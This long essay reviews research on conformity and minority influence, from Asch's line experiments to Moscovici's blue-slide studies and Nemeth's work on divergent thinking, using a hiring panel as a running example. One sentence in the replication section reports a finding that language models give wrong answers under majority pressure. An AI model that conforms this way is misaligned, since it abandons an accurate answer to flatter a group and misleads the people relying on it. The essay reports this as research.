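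A partner helps more than a simple count of the evidence can explain. If a student treats everyone in a group of eight as an equally good observer, having a partner changes the count against him from 7–1 to 6–2. He should still conclude that the majority is probably right, yet students with a partner made only a quarter as many errors as students without one.

But a dissenter's answer can also serve as evidence less directly. Bond explains that Asch saw a unanimous majority as a sample of what anybody would see, so the student had no reason to expect support from people outside the room. One dissenter shows that the sample was less uniform than it seemed. Even the dissenter who chose the worst line may have led students to think that people in this room saw the lines differently, or that the task was harder than it looked. His effect on the students therefore fits either explanation.

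Vernon Allen and John Levine tried to separate the effect of having company from the effect of having evidence in *Social Support and Conformity* (1971). Some participants had a partner with normal vision who agreed with them against the majority. Others had a partner who gave the same answers but wore very thick glasses and, as the participants knew, could hardly see. His support was almost worthless as evidence on the visual task, but it still reduced conformity compared with a unanimous majority, which suggests that company alone helps. The partner with normal vision reduced conformity more, so participants also cared whether their supporter could judge the answer.

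The effect of each added opponent favours the fear explanation. If people treat answers as evidence, the first opponent should matter most, since later ones largely repeat the same information. In Asch's series, a single opponent had hardly any effect, a second raised the error rate by 10 points, and a third added another 18. Bond cites an explanation by the social psychologists Campbell and Fairey that disagreeing with one person is common and carries no stigma, but disagreeing with several at once makes someone stand out.

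Asch's results from taking the partner away are harder to interpret. The partner answered correctly for six rounds, and with his support 18 of 27 students gave no wrong answers. Then he joined the majority, and the students began to conform about as often as if they had never had a partner. In another version, the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean, which Asch had announced in advance. Errors rose after he left, but less than when he changed sides.

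Students whose partner had left yielded less often than students who had never had one, though both were now alone, so the partner's presence was not all that mattered. They may have remembered that another person had seen what they saw, or gained confidence from their earlier resistance. When a partner changes sides, the student loses his company, and the change of mind also looks like evidence against the partner's earlier answers. On a panel, a member who raises a doubt and then withdraws it to keep the peace may leave others no freer to speak than before.

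The effect of money also depends on how clearly people can see the answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) summarises a small experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified figures while two confederates gave the same wrong answers. A prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. A prize gives people who can see the answer a reason to risk standing out, but it gives those who can't see it more reason to rely on others, because being right matters more.

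Both explanations are therefore partly right, and their importance probably varies with the task. Groups do sometimes punish dissenters, but people may fear this more than they need to. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* describes studies in which people greatly overestimated the backlash they would face for departing from their political party's views.

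### When the dissenter has gone

Asch's departing partner helped students keep resisting the same majority. In *Modelling Courage* (1988), Charlan Nemeth and Cynthia Chiles asked whether a dissenter's effect could carry over to a different group. Participants first judged the colour of blue slides, some of them in a group with a confederate who called the slides green. All participants then joined a second group, where a unanimous majority called red slides orange.

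Participants who had not heard the earlier dissenter usually went along with the majority's wrong answer. Those who had were much more likely to say that the slides were red.

The dissenter had been wrong, had spoken about another colour and was no longer there, so the participants had learnt nothing from the dissenter about the red slides and had no ally in the second group. The paper's title gives a better explanation, which is that they had watched somebody disagree with everyone else and could follow the example. They could do this without believing that the blue slides were green. Whether a minority can also change what people privately see or believe is a separate question.

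The result suggests that groups may benefit from a dissenter even in later meetings that the dissenter doesn't attend. But both tasks were about colours, and the second came soon after the first. It would take a longer study to show that a panel member who objects this week makes colleagues more independent next month.

### How well the findings have held up

Researchers have repeated Asch's basic experiment many times, and Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined the results in a 1996 meta-analysis. Franzen and Mader report that it included 44 close replications, in which people gave wrong answers 25% of the time on average, somewhat less than in Asch's own groups. Most of the participants were male American students. More recently, an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found an error rate of 35.4%. FORRT lists it as a successful replication in its database entry *Studies of independence and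 conformity*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that even language models that pass a simple visual test alone may give wrong answers under majority pressure.

Franzen and Mader ran their own version with students in Bern in 2021 and analysed results from 202 of them. Each student sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Students gave the same wrong answers in 33% of those rounds, compared with 25% in another group that received one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The group prize in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment had made students less accurate, but here each student earned money for their own answers and had no obligation to the others.

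Conformity varied widely between rounds. Among the unpaid students, 10% followed the majority in one round and 47% in another. Some of the lines were deliberately close in length, so people may have conformed more often when they were less sure. Measures of intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict who would conform. People who scored higher on openness conformed less, but Franzen and Mader want others to replicate this result before anyone relies on it.

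These replications tested unanimous majorities, so they confirm the pressure on someone who stands alone but not how much a partner relieves it. The evidence here for that relief comes mainly from Asch's variations and from work by Allen and Levine. Bond considered a partner's effect strong enough to exclude experiments with a divided majority from the comparison, since a dissenter can remove most of the conformity that the comparison was meant to measure.

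### Opinions with no right answer

Many groups discuss questions that, unlike the length of a line, have no agreed answer, so Franzen and Mader also asked their students five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. For each question, the confederates all said yes in some groups and all said no in others. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of students said yes if the confederates had said yes, compared with 29% if the confederates had said no. Across the five questions, the difference averaged 38 percentage points.

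Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and compare it with the results for lines. The comparison overstates conformity on the political questions, because the 38-point difference combines the effects of pressure in opposite directions. If both effects were equally strong, each would have shifted answers by about 19 points. No students answered the political questions without hearing a group first, so the data can't show the size of each shift.

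A 2026 experiment gave people more room to express themselves. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura, at Osaka Metropolitan University, asked Americans to imagine that they had just started a new job and been invited to a group chat by three colleagues. Participants knew the colleagues were AI agents. One agent would raise a topic such as gun control or abortion, give an opinion and ask for the newcomer's. All three agents took liberal positions in some chats and conservative ones in others. An AI model then rated what each participant had written, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

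Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026) reports that the study's 360 participants took an average position of +0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones. In a second experiment, which took account of the politics participants had stated beforehand, the gap shrank to half a point (+0.12 versus −0.38). People's own ideology explained 22% of the differences in what they wrote and the mood of the chat explained 4%, so their own views mattered more than the group's, as in Asch's experiment.

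The participants had no real colleagues to offend, so the effect might be larger in a real workplace. But they may have been acting out how a new employee would behave. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*, takes the results to suggest that people in such conversations do not always say what they privately believe. The researchers measured what people wrote, however, so some participants may also have changed their minds. Because the three colleagues always agreed, the experiment does not show whether a dissenting colleague would have freed participants to write what they thought.

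### What this preserves

A dissenter who frees others in this way lets them say what they already think. In Asch's groups, this made answers more accurate because almost every student could see which line was right. But if people privately share a mistake, speaking freely only reveals it. For example, the students who underestimated the length of a book in Nobre and Fontanari's experiment would have been no more accurate if they had stated their guesses more boldly.

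Political questions may have no correct answer, but a group can still find out how far its members agree on them. Three people who each think they are the only doubter look the same from outside as three people with no doubts. One open objection may be enough to reveal whether the others have doubts, whether or not the objection is sound.

If an earlier speaker on the hiring panel had objected to the first candidate, even for a poor reason, the fifth member could have mentioned the evasive referee without being the only one causing trouble. The objection would have helped the fourth member only if it had made the others' agreement less convincing before the fourth member gave up their original rating.

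## How a consistent minority changes private judgement

The dissenters in Asch's experiments helped people report what they could already see. Serge Moscovici wanted to know whether a minority, even a mistaken one, could also change what people see or believe. His best-known experiments used blue slides, and Nemeth and Chiles later used similar ones in their study of courage.

### Blue slides called green

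Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, asked people in groups of six to name the colour of blue slides that varied only in brightness. Everyone had first passed a colour vision test, so nobody could put a strange answer down to colour blindness. Two of the six were confederates. In some groups they called every slide green, and in others they called two-thirds of the slides green and the rest blue.

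The four ordinary members of a group with a consistent pair answered "green" 8.42% of the time, or about three times per person over the 36 slides listed in the study notes *Moscovici et al. (1969)*. An inconsistent pair had almost no effect.

Participants then took another test alone, in which they named the colour of disks between clear blue and clear green. People who had heard the consistent pair called some disks "green" that others usually see as closer to blue. Those who had never said "green" in the group were more likely to do this than those who had. Moscovici saw this as a sign of conversion, because the people who had resisted in public seemed to have changed most in private.

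Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, used the same method to compare minorities with majorities. Each majority group had four confederates and two participants. The table combines the results of both experiments, as Butera and colleagues report them.

| Who called the slides green | "Green" answers from participants | Later test with disks |
|---|---|---|
| **1969** | | |
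| 2 of 6, always | 8.42% | Saw green sooner |
| 2 of 6, two-thirds of the time | 1.25% | No change |
| Nobody (control) | 0.25% | – |
| **1976** | | |
| 2 of 6, always | 10.07% | Saw green sooner |
| 2 of 6, inconsistently | 0.75% | No change |
| 4 of 6, always | 40.16% | No change |
| 4 of 6, inconsistently | 12.07% | No change |
| Nobody (control) | 1.22% | – |

The consistent majority drew four times as many green answers as the consistent minority, but participants who had faced the majority afterwards divided blue from green in the same place as the control group. Consistency also mattered for majorities, since an inconsistent majority of four had little more effect on what participants said than a consistent minority of two.

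The disk results are weak evidence that anyone saw colours differently. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, conceded that people who have heard "green" many times may simply use the word more readily. The 1976 results count somewhat against this explanation, because participants who faced four consistent confederates heard the word at least as often and did not carry it over to the disks.

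### Consistent without being rigid

Moscovici thought that a minority gains influence by showing that it has a clear view and will not give it up. Varying answers in a consistent pattern can show this better than repeating the same answer. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki (1974) mixed bright and dim blue slides and let people name more than one colour. In some groups, two confederates called every slide green. In others, they called the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue, or the reverse. Participants gave more green answers when the confederates followed either pattern than when they repeated "green", and thought the confederates who followed a pattern were more confident and more perceptive.

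When a person's answers change with the slides, others can tell that the person is looking at them, which they can't tell from someone who says "green" every time. Similarly, when people in a line chose between two drugs, others could learn from a deviator only if they understood how that person decided.

A minority that never gives way can also look dogmatic. Gabriel Mugny, a social psychologist in Geneva, argued that a minority deals with two opponents, the powerful people who set the rules and the wider population that lives by them. It has to be uncompromising towards the powerful, or nobody will recognise it as an alternative, but it can negotiate with the population.

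Mugny (1982) compared rigid and flexible versions of texts from ecologist, antimilitarist and xenophobic groups. The group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme in the rigid versions, but only "rather" in favour on some themes in the flexible ones. Readers judged both versions equally consistent, but they generally agreed more openly with the flexible groups. The two styles usually had equal influence on indirect measures. Rigid groups lost influence when readers could blame their rigidity on the members' personalities. In a few studies, readers who found a minority dogmatic moved further away from its position.

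A member of the hiring panel could follow this advice by holding firm on the evasive referee while agreeing that the first candidate gave the better interview.

### Comparison and validation

Moscovici's explanation, conversion theory, starts from what people pay attention to when others disagree with them. If a majority calls a blue slide green, a participant wonders why everybody else sees it differently. They compare their answer with the others', a process Moscovici called *comparison*, and hardly look at the slide again. Going along with the majority settles the disagreement for the moment, but the participant has not reconsidered the slide, so their private judgement is the same once the group has gone.

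If a minority calls the slide green, people first assume the minority is wrong. But if it persists and they can't easily blame something such as poor eyesight or bad motives, they begin to suspect that the claim has some truth and check it against the slide, a process Moscovici called *validation*. They still avoid saying "green", because that would make them deviants too, but trying to see what the minority sees may lead them to start seeing green themselves.

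The theory therefore predicts that majorities mainly change what people say, while minorities mainly change what they think. To detect this hidden change, researchers have to measure opinions when people are less guarded. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, describe three ways to do this: ask in private, ask after some time has passed, or ask about a related matter on which the minority took no position. For example, if a minority has argued that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, researchers might ask whether individuals are.

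Personnaz and Guillon (1985) looked for the two processes directly. They had people who supported abortion discuss it with confederates who opposed it. Some participants faced three opponents alone, and others were in a group of three facing one opponent. Afterwards, participants listened to a recording of the discussion and reported what they had thought and felt at each point. As the discussion went on, the negative reactions of participants facing one opponent focused increasingly on the arguments, while those of participants facing three focused increasingly on their relations with the opponents. This fits the theory well, although participants may have partly reconstructed their thoughts rather than remembered them.

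In a study of opinions, Tafani, Souchet and colleagues (2003) exposed participants to a majority or a minority that defined drugs in an unusual way. As predicted, more people openly followed the majority, but the minority did more to change participants' own idea of what a drug is, and its effect was still present ten days later.

Another of Mugny's experiments, from 1984, shows how easily a minority can lose this advantage. In a task like Asch's, a majority changed people's direct answers and a minority changed only an indirect measure, as Moscovici would expect. Other participants first learned that the task involved optical illusions, and saw with a ruler that lines which looked different were the same length. For them, the majority changed both measures and the minority changed neither. Once people could explain why someone might misjudge the lines, they could assume that the minority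 was mistaken, so they had no reason to check. On the panel, saying "you must have misheard the referee" could have the same effect.

### The afterimage experiments

Moscovici and Personnaz wanted to measure perception without relying on the word "green". People who look at a colour and then at a white screen briefly see an afterimage in the complementary colour. The afterimage is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. If a minority really makes a blue slide look greener, the afterimage should move towards purple. The participants, all women, did not know this rule, so they could not adjust their answers to fit it.

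Each participant sat in a dark room with one confederate. Both wrote down the colour of the same blue slide several times and rated its afterimage on a scale from 1 (yellow) to 9 (purple). The experimenter then told some participants that 18.2% of earlier viewers had seen the slide as green, and told others that 81.8% had. In the next series, the confederate called the slide green aloud on every trial, which was a minority view for the first group and a majority view for the second. Both then made private judgements again. Partway through, the confederate left for an appointment and the participant finished alone.

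Very few participants called the slide green, and those asked generally denied that the confederate had influenced them. But in the first experiment, with 46 women, the afterimages moved towards purple when the confederate represented a minority and not when she represented a majority. These are the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 14 women in each condition.

| The confederate's answer was that of | Before | After, confederate present | After, alone |
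|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 5.10 | 6.35 | 6.59 |
| A majority | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.71 |

The same issue of the journal carried two attempts to repeat the experiment. Doms and Van Avermaet found that the afterimage shifted whether a minority or a majority had called the slide green. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980), in *The influence of the minority on perception*, failed to reproduce the original result. They found the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment, and suggested that suspicion had made them look at the slide more closely.

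Moscovici and Personnaz had called their finding "more suggestive than it is firmly established". In a note added before printing, they argued that Doms and Van Avermaet had confirmed the effect of a minority, and that the confederate's departure might explain the effect of a majority. They added that even a complete refutation would not prove that conformity and innovation are the same, since "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality". That is true, but it also means the experiment cannot lend the theory much support.

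Robin Martin, a psychologist at the University of Wales, explained that closer attention would change the afterimage because the original blue slide also let through a good deal of green light. People who looked harder would take in more of the green, and their afterimage would move towards purple whether a majority or a minority had spoken. With a pure blue slide, closer attention should move the afterimage towards yellow instead. Martin tested this in 1995 and found the shift towards yellow with both majorities and minorities.

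Martin (1998) reported five further experiments in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*. Afterimages drifted towards purple during each series of trials, and they moved after minority or majority influence only when more trials followed the influence than preceded it. Drift does not easily explain the ratings in the table, because that experiment had five trials in each phase and both conditions should have drifted equally. But 14 people per condition is a small sample, and later researchers have not reproduced the difference between minority and majority influence on which the theory depends.

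### What 97 experiments showed

In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues combined the results of 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises their findings. When researchers asked them directly, people who had heard from a minority agreed with it slightly or moderately more than people who had received no message. They agreed significantly more on indirect measures, where they were hardly aware that their answers had anything to do with the minority.

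This supports Moscovici's claim that some of a minority's influence is hidden. Two other results count against his theory. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions, even in private, and about as much on indirect ones, so majorities do change private judgement. People also agreed with a minority no more in private than in public, which fear of embarrassment can't explain. Wood and colleagues concluded that people don't want to think of themselves as siding with deviants, even when no one is watching.

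The gap between direct and indirect influence appeared mainly when the minority was an unusual social group, such as gay students or feminist marchers. When researchers described the minority only by its size, such as 18% of the population, people agreed with it about equally on both measures. A colleague who disagrees about a candidate is probably more like a minority described only by its size, so panel members may have less reason to hide any agreement from themselves.

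Wood and colleagues followed this up in 1996 with students at Texas A&M University. Students who considered their university important to their identity moved towards the view of most of its students, and those who cared less about it did not. In a second study, people who learned that they shared an opinion with a minority group they did not want to resemble moved away from that opinion. In both studies, participants changed their answers by interpreting the question differently.

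Majorities can change what people privately take a question to mean. Allen and Wilder (1980) told participants that everyone in a group had endorsed a selfish-sounding statement about never going out of one's way for others at the cost of one's own enjoyment. Participants decided that "go out of my way" must mean "risk my life", which let them agree too. When they were told that one person in the group had disagreed, they kept the ordinary meaning of being inconvenienced. One supporter can therefore also protect a person's own judgement by keeping the majority from changing how that person interprets the question.

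Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, adds that researchers often fail to find minority influence even on indirect measures. People have little reason to attend to a source they do not identify with, and when they do, they tend to look for faults. Members of one's own group who hold a minority view have more influence. William Crano and colleagues found that people read such members' arguments carefully but with an open mind, then changed their views on related issues more than on the issue itself.

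### One kind of influence or two?

Some psychologists doubt that minorities need a theory of their own. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argue that they influence people in the same way as majorities but have less influence because they are smaller. In social impact theory, a faction's effect depends on the strength of its members (their status or ability, for example), their closeness to the person they are influencing, and their number. If strength and closeness are constant,

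I = sNᵗ

where I is the impact, N is the number of people, s is the impact of one person, and t is less than 1. Each extra person therefore adds less than the one before. Latané and Wolf found values of t between 0.38 and about 0.5 in several sets of data. In one experiment, participants read one-word descriptions of a stranger from up to 24 people and rated how much they would like the stranger. A single description moved the rating by 22 points on average, and the effect grew with roughly the square root of the number of descriptions. When some were favourable and others unfavourable, participants seemed to subtract the smaller effect from the larger.

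Suppose a manager with no opinion of two candidates hears four panel members favour the first and one favour the second. If the exponent t is 0.5 and one person's impact is 1, the four have an impact of √4, or 2, and the dissenter has an impact of 1. The net pull towards the first candidate is 1, half what the four would have exerted unopposed. One person in five can therefore have a large effect without any special process of conversion.

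For people who already belong to a faction, the theory divides the impact of the other side by the impact of their own. In the 1976 slide experiment, this gives √(4/2), or 1.41, for two participants facing four confederates, and √(2/4), or 0.71, for four participants facing two. The majority should have had twice as much influence as the minority, but it drew four times as many green answers. That ratio would require the exponent t to be about 1, which the theory does not allow. The formula therefore fits only loosely, though this doesn't refute the theory, because impact need not translate directly into percentages and the majority may also have seemed more competent.

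The formula also covers only how much people are influenced, not whether they change in public or in private, so it cannot explain why only the consistent minority affected results on the disk test. Latané and Wolf replied that failed attempts to replicate the afterimage findings had undermined the distinction between public and private change.

They did accept that minorities sometimes win over whole societies, but they thought this happens only when the minority is demonstrably more correct. Members of a majority may go on assuring one another of something that is no longer true until somebody points out the error, as the child did by saying that the Emperor had no clothes. This is closer to the way a partner freed Asch's students than to conversion. If the Emperor had been dressed, people would have ignored the child. By the same reasoning, a minority that called blue slides green should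 have converted nobody.

Diane Mackie raised a different objection to Moscovici in 1987. She argued that if many people have reached a view independently, it is more likely to be right, so someone who disagrees with them has good reason to study their arguments. A few dissenters are easier to dismiss. Her *objective consensus* account therefore predicts that majorities should produce the deeper change that Moscovici attributed only to minorities.

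Mackie's participants all supported, mildly or strongly, the idea that the United States should maintain a military balance in the Western hemisphere. They listened to a recorded discussion with four equally persuasive arguments on each side, then learned which side most students took. Across four experiments, participants who learned that the majority disagreed with them moved towards its position, both on the issue and on related ones. The change was still present a week later and was associated with more thought about the majority's arguments. Participants who learned that only a minority disagreed with them did not change in this way.

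Other researchers still found that people thought more carefully about a minority's message, and Martin and Hewstone (2003) proposed that the results depended on the topic. They found that people thought harder about a majority's message when it argued for something that would harm their own interests, as many participants at the time believed a single European currency would. When the message posed no such threat, as with voluntary euthanasia, people thought harder about a minority's message.

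In a later model, Martin and Hewstone added the importance of the issue as a factor. People who care little about an issue tend to go by how many people hold each view, and people who care a great deal examine both sides' arguments. A minority has its advantage when people care a moderate amount and could think carefully but need a prompt. Under these conditions, opinions formed after hearing a minority resisted counterarguments better, lasted longer and predicted behaviour better than opinions formed after hearing a majority.

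Conversion therefore seems possible in some circumstances, and majorities can cause it too. The evidence does not support Moscovici's stronger claim that majorities can only make people comply.

### A shrinking field and its missing groups

Research on the question has declined since its peak in the 1990s. In *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change*, Radmila Prislin (2022) counted 238 separate empirical studies from 1960 to 2011, but only 33 from 2012 to 2020, fewer than four a year.

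Prislin argues that the field also moved away from Moscovici's original question of how minorities change societies. He imagined that some members of the majority would change their minds privately, cautiously tell others, and eventually become numerous enough to establish a new norm. Most researchers studied only the first step, by giving individuals a message to read and measuring their opinions. This suited the wider interest in how people process information and was much cheaper than studying groups over time.

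The procedure had also changed. The early experiments put a faction of confederates in the room, but many later ones only told participants what percentage of people supported a message. Papastamou and Prodromitis (2019), in *Size Versus Intensity of Majority and Minority Consensus to a Persuasive Message*, object that this measures the effect of support for a message instead of the influence of a group. They also point out a flaw in the slide experiments, where four people who call a blue slide green outnumber the other two but still hold a view that almost everyone outside the room would reject. The experiments may therefore have compared a large deviant group with a small one.

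According to Prislin, people who read a minority's message mostly change their opinions in private and on related issues, but groups that must discuss a question and agree on an answer often show open changes of opinion on the question itself. This difference matters when applying the results to a panel. Minorities rarely prevail in either setting, and when they do, it is usually by making the majority doubt its own position.

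### Influence is not the same as information

The two confederates in the slide experiments gave wrong answers. To the extent that they influenced other people, they shifted judgements in the same wrong direction, and averaging more judgements cannot remove an error that everybody shares. Prislin similarly points out that disastrous movements such as Nazism began with a minority.

If one member of the hiring panel persuades the other four to prefer the second candidate, the panel is as unanimous as before. It may now be right, but its five votes could again rest on one person's reading of the evidence. If the four change their minds only in private, the dissenter has influenced them a good deal, but the vote and the minutes will still show agreement on the first candidate. Measuring how far people moved towards the dissenter therefore can't show whether the group has gained informational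 diversity. That would require asking what evidence each member now relies on and whether they looked at it themselves.

Martin's experiment with the pure blue slide separates the two effects. After people heard somebody call the slide green, their afterimages shifted towards the colour that a blue slide produces. Nobody came to see the slide as green, but if Martin's explanation is right, the minority's claim made participants look at it more carefully. A mistaken objection on the panel might likewise lead a member to recheck the references and find something that neither the objector nor the majority had noticed.

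## How hearing dissent changes the way people think

Martin's experiment suggested that a false claim can make people look more carefully without persuading them. Charlan Nemeth had already proposed a theory of such effects in 1986, arguing that when a minority persists, others consider more sides of the issue and re-examine their premises. The theory predicts that they will then make better decisions, even if they never agree with the minority.

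### Stress and the range of attention

Nemeth's explanation begins with the stress people feel when most of their group disagrees with them. They suspect that the group is right and fear its disapproval. As Butera and colleagues explain, stress narrows attention, so people concentrate on the majority's answer and overlook other possibilities. In *Estabilidad de la posición de una facción e influencia* (1982), an early version of the argument, Nemeth suggested that people in this position mainly try to work out whether they or the majority are right. Nemeth later called this *convergent thinking*.

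Members of a majority who hear a minority disagree feel less stress, because they assume that the minority is wrong and can do little to punish them. But a persistent minority makes them reconsider, as Moscovici also thought. They can then look at more of the problem and may notice answers that neither side has proposed, which is called divergent thinking. In *Minority Influence, Attitude Change, and Divergent Thinking*, Smith (1996) identifies it by whether people produce many ideas and whether those ideas are of different kinds.

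Moscovici expected people to scrutinise the minority's claims, while Nemeth expected them to re-examine the issue itself and treat the minority's view as one possibility among several. The benefit she predicted therefore does not depend on the minority being right. The minority only has to prompt people to search for answers, and what they find depends on the problem.

People can still be hostile to a dissenter even when they feel less stress. In a mock trial that Nemeth and Joel Wachtler ran in the 1970s, a confederate argued for giving an injured person only a small award. The other participants laughed at the confederate, and one threatened to hurt the confederate to demonstrate "pain and suffering". Nemeth also observed that minorities rarely have any influence in the first minutes of a discussion, so a dissenter may have to put up with ridicule before the others start to consider the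 argument.

### Hidden figures, letters and lists

The best-known test is by Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*. People in groups of six saw slides with a standard figure and six comparison figures, and had to say which of the six contained the standard. Three did, of which one was easy to spot and two were hard. Four confederates in some groups, and two in others, all named the easy figure and the same hard one, which was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Control groups had no confederates.

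Participants who faced four confederates were more likely to give the same two answers as the confederates. Those who faced two confederates more often found figures that the confederates had not named. These extra answers tended to be correct, whereas a wish to be different or a greater readiness to guess should have produced more wrong answers as well. The effect occurred whether the hard figure the minority named was right or wrong.

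In 1987 Nemeth and Kwan asked people to find words in strings of letters, which they could read forwards, backwards or in a mixed order. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, by Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, reports that people facing a majority adopt its method, while people who hear a minority use all the methods available. Participants who heard a minority also found more words overall.

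Nemeth and Kwan (1985) measured originality in an earlier experiment. Participants heard either a majority or a minority call blue stimuli green, then said what the words "blue" and "green" brought to mind. Those who had heard the minority gave more associations, and less common ones, than those who had heard the majority or a control group that had heard neither. After their first association, participants who had heard the majority gave more conventional answers than the control group. So the minority made people more original, and the majority made them less so. But uncommon associations aren't necessarily better, and both words came from the disagreement people had just heard.

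Dissent can also affect how much people remember. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments in which people listened to recorded lists of words and learned which category of word others had noticed first. When they learned only once that some people had noticed a different category, it did not matter whether those people were a majority or a minority. When they learned it on three trials, those who had heard about a minority remembered more words than those who had heard about a majority. In the second experiment, people exposed to a consistent minority remembered more than a control group, but those exposed to an inconsistent one did not. As with the blue slides, a minority had to be consistent to have an effect, although here nobody had to accept its view.

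In *Dissent and the Search for Information*, Nemeth and Rogers (1996) studied what people choose to read. They predicted that people who heard a minority disagree would want more information and would look for it on all sides of the issue. Butera and colleagues list this among the effects the experiments found. On a hiring panel, it would mean that members asked for more evidence about both candidates, not only the one in dispute.

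Some of these effects can occur even when people never meet the minority. A caption in a Macmillan textbook describes a study by Mucchi-Faina and colleagues (1991) about promoting tourism in Perugia. Participants had more creative ideas for marketing two of the city's landmarks when they thought a minority, rather than a majority, had suggested using them.

In two studies reported in *Minority influence and argument generation*, Robin Martin (1996) tested Nemeth's theory against Moscovici's by having people read a minority's text and then write down arguments on the issue. They did not write more arguments than a control group in either study, but their arguments covered a wider range than the text did, and independent judges rated them as more original. Some participants had first spent 45 minutes in a dark, soundproof room, which Martin expected to reduce their mental effort. These participants'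 arguments covered a narrower range and stayed closer to the minority's text. Dissent seems to have changed the direction of people's thinking more than its amount, as Nemeth predicted, but only when they were willing to make an effort.

### Groups that talk

In most of these experiments, participants gave separate answers and did not have to persuade anyone. People who expect an argument may use their extra thinking to win it. Smith, Tindale and Dugoni studied this in five-person groups that discussed whether English should be the official language of the United States. Some groups were unanimous, and others had one or two members who disagreed with the rest. Afterwards, each person worked alone to list arguments for and against their own position.

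People exposed to a minority listed more thoughts than members of unanimous groups, including more arguments against their own side. But they might only have been repeating what the dissenters had said, so the researchers compared each list with a transcript of the discussion. When they counted only the thoughts that nobody had mentioned, people exposed to a minority had more arguments for their own side than members of unanimous groups did, but not more against it. Smith suggests they were preparing their defence.

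The participants also listed thoughts about same-sex marriage, which the groups had not discussed. On that topic, people who had been exposed to a minority produced more thoughts in total and more arguments against their own position. Dissent may therefore open people's minds more on issues where they are not defending a position. This result is less useful to a panel than the one with the hidden figures, because a panel has to decide the disputed question.

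Two other studies of groups were more encouraging. Van Dyne and Saavedra (1996) privately instructed some members of existing work groups to dissent over a period of time. *Minority influence in organizations* (De Dreu and Beersma, 2001) reports that these groups had more creative ideas than groups without such a member. The dissenters found the role stressful, although their colleagues rated them fairly well. *Minority Influence, Status, and the Generation of Novel Ideas* reports "some support" for the predictions that groups produce more novel ideas after hearing minority views, and that they produce more when the person expressing those views has higher status.

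Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested whether permission to criticise would be enough to help groups produce ideas. In the American half of their study, 52 groups of five women at Berkeley, one of whom only took notes, spent 20 minutes suggesting ways to reduce traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. Groups told to debate and criticise produced more ideas than groups with no special instructions, but not reliably more than groups following the usual brainstorming rule against criticism. After the discussion, members of both the debating and the brainstorming groups thought of more new ideas than members of groups without instructions.

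### More complex reasoning

Deborah Gruenfeld, a psychologist at Stanford, studied a different sign of divergent thinking called *integrative complexity*, which means recognising that there are several reasonable views of a question and working out how they relate. Someone who writes only that people on welfare should work for the state would get the lowest score. A person who also sees reasons against forcing them to work would score higher, and one who explains how to weigh the reasons on each side would score higher still.

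Gruenfeld applied this measure to opinions of the US Supreme Court. Justices who wrote for a majority that faced dissent reasoned in more complex ways than dissenters or justices who wrote for a unanimous court. Case difficulty would not explain why dissenters wrote less complex opinions about the same cases, though cases that divide the court may be harder. The pattern fits Nemeth's theory that people think more broadly when they face a minority and more narrowly when they face a majority. But majorities did not always respond this way. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) reports that their reasoning was less complex when they overturned a precedent than when they defended the status quo.

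Justices might also write in a balanced way to placate colleagues, without thinking differently in private. To test for this, Gruenfeld, Thomas-Hunt and Kim (1998), in *Cognitive Flexibility, Communication Strategy, and Integrative Complexity in Groups*, ran an experiment in which the minority would sometimes see what people wrote and sometimes would not. De Dreu and Beersma report that members of the majority scored higher in both cases, so tact alone cannot explain the difference.

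These results concern individuals, but Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, measured what groups produced together. They asked students at a German university whether people on welfare should have to work for the state, and used the answers to form groups of four whose members either agreed or disagreed. Each group had 25 minutes to write a joint statement. Trained readers then scored the statement's complexity from 1 to 7 without knowing which kind of group had written it.

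In some of the disagreeing groups, two members who shared an opinion began the discussion. After seven minutes they summarised it, and a third member with a different opinion joined them. They summarised the discussion again before the fourth member arrived. Another 28 students wrote statements alone.

| Who wrote the statement | Number | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed | 12 groups | 2.33 |
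| Groups that disagreed | 12 groups | 3.00 |
| Groups that disagreed and summarised in stages | 12 groups | 3.75 |
| People working alone | 28 people | 3.00 |

Groups that disagreed scored higher than groups that agreed, but with only 12 groups of each kind, the gap could be due to chance. The groups that disagreed also scored no higher than people working alone. Perhaps disagreement mainly keeps discussion from narrowing people's thinking, without taking them beyond what they could do by themselves.

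Of the 12 groups that summarised in stages, eight wrote a more complex statement than any of their members had written beforehand, compared with two of the 12 in each of the other kinds of group. Hearing a different view gave these groups more material, and the procedure made them combine it. Their members also arrived one at a time, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the summaries.

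### Is it just surprise?

Other psychologists have proposed a simpler explanation, that dissent makes people think because they pay attention to whatever surprises them. Most people expect others to share their opinions, so they are surprised when a majority disagrees with them but not when a minority does. This would lead them to think more about a majority's view, as in Mackie's experiments.

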